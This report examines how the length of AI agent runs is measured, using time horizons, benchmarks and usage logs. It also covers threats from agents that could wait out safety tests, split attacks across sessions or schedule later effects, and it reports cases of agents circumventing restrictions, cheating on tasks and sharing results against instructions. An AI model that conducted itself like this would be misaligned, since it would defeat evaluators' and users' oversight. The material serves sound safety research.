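Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and h and β are fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, while β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The formula then simplifies to h/(h + t), which gives this model about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

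METR has since enlarged the set of tasks and measured newer models:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
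| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | – |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the fifth comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The figure for Astra comes from Faisal's press coverage of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The rows are not perfectly comparable because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

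The trend is more certain than any single row. Of the 228 tasks in January's set, 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated how long the rest take. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

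### Human hours, agent hours and waiting

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a horizon of a work week doesn't mean that an agent can run by itself for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a 2026 post for METR, one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

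The horizon doesn't measure planning depth either. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent could complete a week of such work by reacting to one error message at a time, without planning even an hour ahead.

METR also doesn't count a task as long merely because it contains a lot of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could solve them in parallel. A two-day wait can't be divided among people in this way, but it isn't labour. So should plan B (retraining the spam filter with a 48-hour job) count as a two-day task or a very short one?

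In its published method, METR times people's successful attempts and mentions no deduction for time spent waiting for a computation, so if someone starts a program and watches it run for 20 minutes, those minutes presumably count. This doesn't affect the seven machine-learning research tasks, because Kwa and colleagues gave each a fixed length of eight hours, however people divided that time between work and waiting. The phrase "serial human labor" suggests that waiting would not count.

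The ambiguity probably makes little difference to METR's existing results, because the tasks leave little room for long waits. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the human testers mostly had to stop at eight hours, too soon to complete plan B. But if METR adds tasks that take weeks, some will involve waiting for experiments, and the same task could have two very different lengths. If plan B takes a person half an hour of work, its length is 30 minutes counting only labour and 48.5 hours counting the wait as well, a difference of more than six doublings.

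The horizon also depends on the kind of work. The METR post gives horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the November results on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

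Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-style estimates from a general index of model ability, but even a much smaller gap would mean that a benchmark horizon overstates what an agent can do in a particular workplace.

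### Businesses on a simulated calendar

Some benchmarks measure length in simulated days and let the agent skip ahead. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Most tools move the simulated clock forward by minutes or hours, and one ends the day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, about $2,200, compared with about $840 for a person who tried the same task. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

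Several of these failures were failures to wait properly. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, for example by assuming stock had arrived when it was still on its way. Some then became stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges and stopped running the business. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to fully explain them.

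A run of Vending-Bench can last 2,000 messages and use more than 20 million tokens. Because the limit is in messages, the number of simulated days depends on how many messages the agent uses per day. An agent that uses 10 reaches day 200, while one that uses 50 reaches only day 40. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, instead sets the length of a run at one simulated year. Runs take about 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day.

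*YC-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to a start-up company. Over a simulated year, the agent chooses contracts, assigns employees and has to meet a growing payroll, and it uses a command to move the clock forward. The agent starts with $200,000. Of 12 models, only three consistently finished with more than that, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. The harness removes older messages from the context, so the agent can keep information only by writing it in a scratchpad. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success.

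In both benchmarks, each day of waiting costs money, in fees or wages, like the hourly penalty that made plan A (patching the filter by hand) better than plan B in the semi-Markov model. They therefore test waiting better than Shi and colleagues' benchmark, which measures delay in turns.

However, the waiting is simulated. A month passes instantly, and the next message gives the agent the new date. The benchmarks therefore test whether an agent can choose when to wait and remember why, but not whether its session, passwords and running jobs would still work after a real month.

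### Planning depth in tool calls

Two studies use "planning horizon" to mean something closer to planning depth. One of them, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), defines the horizon as the number of steps an agent plans before it runs any tools. The study compares agents that plan one tool call at a time with agents that write a complete plan first and revise it only if a call fails.

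The tasks were questions that required several lookups, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google's workforce, find Instagram's parent company, look up that company's workforce and compare the two numbers. This plan has four calls. Its depth, the length of the longest chain of calls that depend on one another, is only three because the Google lookup can run alongside the Instagram lookups.

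Otani and colleagues tested four models on about 3,000 questions and found no statistical evidence that planning one call at a time was more accurate than planning every call in advance, even when plans were deeper or tools were less tolerant of errors. Planning everything in advance used a third to half as many tokens. An agent can therefore have a longer planning horizon but a shorter run, measured in tokens.

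By this definition, plan B has a depth of three however long its job takes, so an agent could easily write it all out beforehand. But Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks in stable environments, and say that planning step by step may still be better when conditions change. While the agent waits two days, for example, the user might switch to another mail service, and an agent that revises its plan only after a failed call could continue with the old plan.

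In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents consider later consequences at all. They treated ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a "greedy" policy, which picks the action with the best immediate score. They tested this with questions that required an agent to follow a chain of links through a database of facts. Some links were "myopic traps" that looked best at the first step but led away from the answer.

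Greedy agents often chose the traps, and so did agents using beam search, which keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by their scores so far. Agents that simulated some of the following steps before choosing avoided many more traps. The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first choice, and they all failed when the researchers forced a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused the difference between methods, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, the small model used by default.

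Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the policy gives a higher immediate score to action a than to action b. There is always a possible environment in which a leads to no reward and b leads to an arbitrarily large one. The greedy policy picks a and gets zero, while a policy that looks one step further can find the reward. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the score doesn't already reflect the future. A language model's preference for an action might reflect what usually follows it, as when a model submits a job because it has learned that jobs produce results.

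In both studies, an agent looks ahead over actions, so the search depth it needs depends on the harness. A search just deep enough to find plan B's reward after a single sleep would miss the reward if the agent had to check every hour.

### A constant failure rate

Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks? In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. A task might consist of many parts, for instance, with failure in any of them ruining the whole. The probability of success is then

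p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. Each additional h halves the chance of success, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life. The model makes it easy to calculate horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of h, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks only if they took about 35 minutes.

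METR's data only roughly fit a constant failure rate per minute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR's curve gives 15. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, rather than the predicted third. This suggests that the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and aren't independent measurements.

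Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of them and always failed on another third. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, six runs of a task would all have the same outcome at most about 7% of the time. Most failures therefore seem to depend on the task rather than on bad luck partway through. This could also explain a falling failure rate, since an agent that has lasted an hour is more likely to be working on a task it can do.

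Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the model in data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AIs, although difficulty rose fairly steadily with length outside that range. A constant failure rate would make a 30-minute task clearly harder than a 2-minute one.

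Even as an approximation, the model works only with the right unit. The estimates for plan B below are calculated from Ord's formula and are not published results. They assume that the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and that the plan contains half an hour of human work.

| What raises the chance of failure | Length of plan B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 30 minutes | 99% |
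| Human working time plus waiting | 48.5 hours | 43% |
| Tool calls, at 1% each | 3 calls | 97% |

The second row is almost certainly wrong for an agent that sleeps, because Ord's failure rate comes from tasks in which people were mostly working. But the first row leaves out the risk of failure during the wait, so a better estimate would use separate rates for working and waiting. If the chance of failure while waiting were 0.1% per hour, plan B would succeed about 94% of the time.

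### Testing an agent that can outlast the test

Benchmarks of ability assume that the agent is trying to succeed, but tests for dangerous behaviour can't always assume that the agent will reveal what it would do later. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that for some agents no safe test is likely to work. They mean "long-term planning agents", which prefer plans they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time.

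Suppose such an agent's goal is to maximize its reward. People can withhold the reward, so the agent has an incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance. A test that gives a sufficiently capable agent a real chance to do this is itself dangerous. If the test gives no real chance, an agent that recognizes this has a reason to behave well until a better opportunity comes, so passing is little evidence of safety. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments control the resources needed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and forbid developers to build them.

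An agent that can wait may not have to recognize a test, because it could behave well for the first 90 days wherever it was. This report infers the consequences for the length of a test, which don't come from Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose developers think there is an 80% chance that an agent is harmless, a 10% chance that it would misbehave at once, and a 10% chance that it would wait 90 days before misbehaving. If the agent passes a one-week test, they can rule out immediate misbehavior, and the chance that it is harmless rises to 89%. Passing a 60-day test would also leave them at 89%. Only a test of more than 90 days could show whether the agent was harmless or waiting, and if it were waiting for evidence that testing had ended, no test would be long enough.

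How long an agent would wait to misbehave depends on how it discounts future gains. Suppose misbehaving during a test brings it a gain of 1 before the evaluators stop it, while misbehaving afterwards brings 100. An agent with a discount factor of 0.98 per hour would misbehave during the test if it lasted more than about nine and a half days. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per call would do so if the test took more than about 458 calls. If this second agent could sleep through most of a year-long test, the later gain would lose little of its value. A ten-day test with at least 500 calls spread throughout would expose both agents, but neither the duration nor the number of calls would be enough alone. An agent that doesn't discount would wait until the test ended, however long it lasted.

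In Plan C, an agent schedules a command to run a week after its session closes. This raises a different problem because the agent acts during the test and only the effect comes later. An evaluator who checked the computer's schedule could find the command on the first day, whereas an intention to misbehave later would leave nothing to find.

### Replies to Cohen and colleagues

One reply is to test what an agent can do instead of what it wants. If an agent couldn't cause a disaster even by trying, its patience doesn't matter. Clymer and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers have committed to deciding which precautions they need by measuring dangerous capabilities.

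A time horizon is a poor basis for an inability argument about agents that wait, because it measures how much work an agent can do, and a harmful plan can require very little. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes might be able to copy the user's mail password and use it a week later. Inability arguments also need some assurance that the agent isn't deliberately doing badly on the test, which is a version of the same problem.

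A second reply assumes the worst about the agent and tests the safeguards around it. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had people design attacks on behalf of a model that might be trying to insert hidden flaws into code, and measured how often the safeguards caught the flaws. The test doesn't depend on the model revealing its intentions, because the attackers supply the bad behaviour. To cover waiting, the test must also let the attackers wait, for example by splitting an attack between two sessions, leaving a note for a later run or scheduling a command for after the test. A safeguard that examines each session separately might miss all of these.

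Evaluators could run long tests in less time by simulating the calendar. They could move the date forward six months in an afternoon and see what the agent does. This works only if the agent believes the simulated date. A single web page or file with the real date could reveal the simulation, and an agent that noticed would know it was being tested, which is the situation Cohen and colleagues describe.

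Present agents often misbehave where evaluators can see it. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the agent had cheated. Some people might conclude that the argument doesn't apply to present agents, since they evidently don't hide all their misbehaviour until after the test. But tests are best at finding behaviour that benefits the agent during the test, such as cheating for a higher score. This cheating is much weaker evidence about behaviour that would benefit the agent only months later. Cohen and colleagues were also writing about agents capable enough to escape human control, and the absence of such behaviour in weaker agents doesn't answer their argument.

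### What a risk evaluation should record

No single measure of length covers all these cases. The five quantities below are a proposal based on them, and each shows something the others can miss.

| Quantity | How to count it | What it misses by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | One for each step, with a separate count of operations inside scripts | Long waits between steps |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and text that it writes, counted separately | Anything that happens while the model isn't running |
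| Active time | Time in which the model is writing or its tools are doing work that it follows | Jobs that run while the agent is asleep |
| Waiting time | All other time between the start and end of the run, with a list of what ran meanwhile | Effects after the run ends |
| Latest possible effect | The last moment at which anything the agent started, saved, sent or scheduled could still change something | How likely or serious the effect is |

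Recording active and waiting time separately shows how much of a run the agent spent working. In the AgentTime experiments, for example, some agents finished on time only because they had gone to sleep, but a log of total hours would look the same if they had worked throughout. The list of what ran during the wait shows whether other agents or machines were working for the agent while it slept. If a test uses a simulated calendar, evaluators should record simulated and real time separately.

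The latest possible effect is the hardest to determine because a log of the run doesn't contain it. At the end of a test, evaluators would have to look for scheduled commands, jobs on outside services, files that later runs will read, and copies of passwords. They could then keep watching until the last effect occurs or remove its cause. For plan C, deleting the scheduled command moves the latest effect from a week after the session to the moment of deletion.

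Some of an agent's effects have no definite end. If an agent sends someone an email, that person might act on it tomorrow or in ten years, even if the agent's files are deleted. The evaluator should then record the limit as unknown instead of using the end of the session. A test on a sealed computer avoids this problem because the evaluators can erase everything the agent could have affected, but they also learn less about an agent that will have email when people use it.

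## Observations of agents in use

Records of ordinary use show how long agents run when people choose the tasks, and how much of that time the model is not computing. They also include failures that no test was designed to detect. None of them covers a wait like the one in plan B (retraining the spam filter with a 48-hour job), so applying them to that plan means extrapolating.

### Where the time goes

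TraceLab, a project at the University of Washington, publishes logs of developers' sessions with Claude Code and Codex. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues analysed about 4,300 sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. They divided the time into waiting for the user's next message, text generation by the model, and tool execution. They call the waiting time "human thinking", although it includes time when the user was away and had left the session open.

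| Time included | Waiting for the user | Model generating text | Tools running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Whole sessions, with each wait for the user capped at one hour | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Only from a user's message to the final response | – | 41% | 60% |

The median session lasted five minutes, but the average was 8.2 hours because people left a few sessions open for days. The median request took 38 seconds from the user's message to the final response, and only 1% of requests took longer than 44 minutes. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls and 85% of the total tool time.

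When these agents waited for the user, one wait in a hundred lasted more than 13.9 hours, long enough for earlier tool results to become outdated. But a person chose the length of those waits, so they aren't evidence of how long an agent would choose to wait. The sample is also small and consists of developers, many of them doing research.

### Two latencies for one tool call

Codex logs two durations for most tool calls. The end-to-end latency runs from the moment the model writes the call to the moment the harness records the output. The internal latency is the running time that the tool runner reports. For each call, the gap between them is

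R = max(0, T_end-to-end − T_internal)

The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives totals from a later, larger version of the data:

| Codex tool | Calls | End-to-end | Internal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls with both durations | 338,000 | 598.6 hours | 470.1 hours | 129.7 hours |
| exec_command, which starts commands | 248,000 | 162.2 hours | 53.6 hours | 108.7 hours |
| write_stdin, which polls running commands or sends them input | 74,000 | 429.3 hours | 411.5 hours | 18.7 hours |

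The gaps total 129.7 hours, which is only an upper bound on how long agents waited for people to approve their actions. Codex can ask for permission before it runs a command, and approval probably explains some of the longest gaps, since most of the total comes from the tool that starts commands. But the gaps also include automatic approval checks, scheduling and the time a command line takes to start, and the released logs don't record approvals. Half of the gaps lasted no more than 0.16 seconds, too short for a person to have read anything, and one in a hundred lasted more than ten seconds.

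The bound doesn't cover other kinds of waiting. Codex spent about 23,000 hours waiting for users' next messages, according to the SyFI TraceLab overview of the same data. Time an agent sleeps inside a call counts as internal latency. If plan B's agent slept for 48 hours in one call, both latencies would be 48 hours and the gap would be about zero. If the agent instead ended its turn and the user came back two days later, neither latency would include the wait, and Zhu and colleagues' method would count it as human thinking.

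Codex normally splits such a wait into many calls. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that a command that runs for more than about a second continues in the background by default, and Codex polls it with write_stdin. That tool accounts for 72% of the end-to-end time, so most of the logged tool time is an agent waiting for something it started earlier. Much of that waiting time is probably spent on real computation, because Python programs took up 36% of the traceable command time.

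An average write_stdin call lasts about 21 seconds, and the model often writes about 40 tokens to make one. At that rate, plan B's wait would take about 8,300 calls and 330,000 tokens instead of a single call.

### How long agents run without a person

AI companies have published figures for how long agents run, but in different units. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the elapsed time per turn in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so it can contain many passes through the loop. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

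Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and turns get longer when users attempt harder tasks. Turn duration rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users also end some long turns themselves. In a sample of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

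OpenAI's figures for Codex are much higher, partly because they add up the hours of agents that run at the same time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI employee using Codex had 2.5 hours of agent turns on June 11, 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day. The 71 hours are equivalent to about three agents running around the clock for one day, rather than one agent working for three days.

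Johnston and colleagues also remove every gap of more than 30 minutes between responses, because long gaps usually mean that the agent has paused or is waiting for the user. Plan B's 48-hour sleep would therefore add nothing to the total, and 48 hourly checks would add only the seconds the checks take. If the agent checked every 20 minutes, all 48 hours would count.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use in agent-workdays of eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported a newer figure from OpenAI, which showed that agents finished without human help 46% of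 research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by May about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times from transcripts, and OpenAI advises treating them as a rough guide.

| Published figure | Unit | How a 48-hour sleep would count |
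|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile | Elapsed time in one turn | As 48 hours if the agent sleeps within the turn, but not if it ends the turn and a schedule wakes it |
| Johnston and colleagues: 71 hours at the 99th percentile | Agent-hours per user per day, summed over parallel agents | Not at all |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Total agent running time, in units of eight hours | Depends on whether running time includes idle gaps |
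| Udinmwen: 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Human working time | Only if the estimate of human time includes waiting |

### OpenAI's model for very long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what went wrong with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored what it did.

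Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. This model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, which in one case took about an hour. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

Many safeguards for AI assistants judge one action at a time, by blocking it, allowing it or asking the user. OpenAI found this was not enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. It therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better.

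OpenAI tested the monitoring by recreating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the set of situations was small, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure.

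The company advises that evaluations should match "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", but it doesn't specify a unit for that length. For the failures it describes, steps and tokens probably matter more than hours. Each attempt gives the agent another chance to get around a restriction, and an instruction is easier to lose in a longer text, but a two-day sleep adds no attempts and almost no text. A summary can also leave an instruction out. Harnesses summarize the text when it approaches the model's limit, which Zhu and colleagues found in about 10% of sessions.

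Other failures could depend on how long the agent sleeps, because in the meantime permissions expire, people change their minds and other agents edit the same files. An evaluation that matched only the number of steps in deployment would miss these problems, and a test of the right length could still be mostly sleep. Evaluators would have to match both steps and elapsed time, which is one reason to record decisions and waiting time separately.

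### Effects that pass from one run to another

A monitor that reviews a whole run can still miss a plan that continues in the next one. When a run ends, the model loses its context, but anything it saved elsewhere remains, and a later run can continue the plan by reading what was saved and acting on it. Notes in a memory file are the simplest example, since they are written to guide the next run.

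In Codex, a skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can use whenever it does a certain kind of task. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% by mid-June. With a skill, users don't have to explain a task again each time. But an agent with permission to edit a skill can also change how later runs behave, including runs that other people start.

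Some products may let the agent arrange its own next run. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which summarizes a report in *Wired*, describes a Persistent mode that OpenAI was testing for Codex. The mode would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions and decide what to do next partly from earlier interactions with the user.

Agents with no connection to each other can affect one another through public websites. OpenAI's long-running model found a faster way to train a small language model and posted it on a public page, although its instructions were to share its results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing, read the page, used the method in a later entry and credited the source. TNW's *No monitoring system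 caught the German wiki* describes a 2026 case in which agents exchanged messages through a public wiki, though the evidence about who ran them is circumstantial.

The Opus case shows that one run can affect another without the two sharing a plan. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's model posted the method so that another company's model would use it. For a plan to continue, a later run also has to take up the earlier run's goal, for example by following a to-do list the earlier run left. Whether training encourages an agent to leave such a list depends on whether the later run's results fall within the incentivized episode.

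Current records make these links hard to find. Anthropic can link sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but it can't reliably group separate requests to its public API into sessions, so it can't follow a plan across those requests. TraceLab removes the text of messages and tool results to protect privacy, so researchers can't check whether an agent in one session read a note written in another.

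Ending the session stops a plan only if developers also control what passes between runs. They can clear or review the agent's memory, files and schedule, but they can't do the same for a public page that strangers have already copied.

### Persistence and patience

Many of the most striking observations come from case reports, which investigate one incident in detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated over several days through a shared message board. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

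A case report can establish that something happened, in what order, and which safeguards failed to stop it. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that agents never do such a thing. But a case report can't show how often agents do it, because that requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also can't easily identify the cause. OpenAI's long-running model differed from earlier models in both its training and the length of its runs, so its failures don't show that longer runs alone would make an older model behave the same way.

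Case reports also seldom distinguish persistence from patience. An agent is persistent if it keeps working towards a goal over many steps, even after repeated failures, and patient if it waits for a later result when it could have had something sooner. An agent that tries 120 ways around a restriction in an hour is persistent, but it hasn't shown that it would wait until tomorrow. Choosing plan B over the ten-minute patch shows patience, even though the agent makes only three calls.

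The hour in OpenAI's account is evidence of persistence rather than patience, because the model was trying to get around the restriction. A multi-day incident isn't necessarily evidence of patience either. If many short runs each read a message board and act immediately, the activity can go on for days without any agent waiting. Even waiting may not show patience, since an agent that polls a test for 20 minutes may have no other useful work to do.

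The two properties need different safeguards. A monitor that pauses a run after several failed attempts would stop the agent that keeps trying, but an agent that sleeps until a restriction expires may never make a failed attempt. To catch that agent, a monitor would have to detect what the agent was waiting for.

Researchers might be able to separate persistence from patience using ordinary logs, without a special experiment. On a shared computer cluster, similar jobs can wait ten minutes in the queue one day and 20 hours the next, for reasons unrelated to the agent. Researchers could compare how often agents return to their original goal after short and long waits that involve similar numbers of steps. They could then compare runs of similar duration but different numbers of steps. TraceLab's public data include the times and step counts but not the text that would show whether an agent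 had kept its goal, so this study would need full logs from a company or from volunteers.
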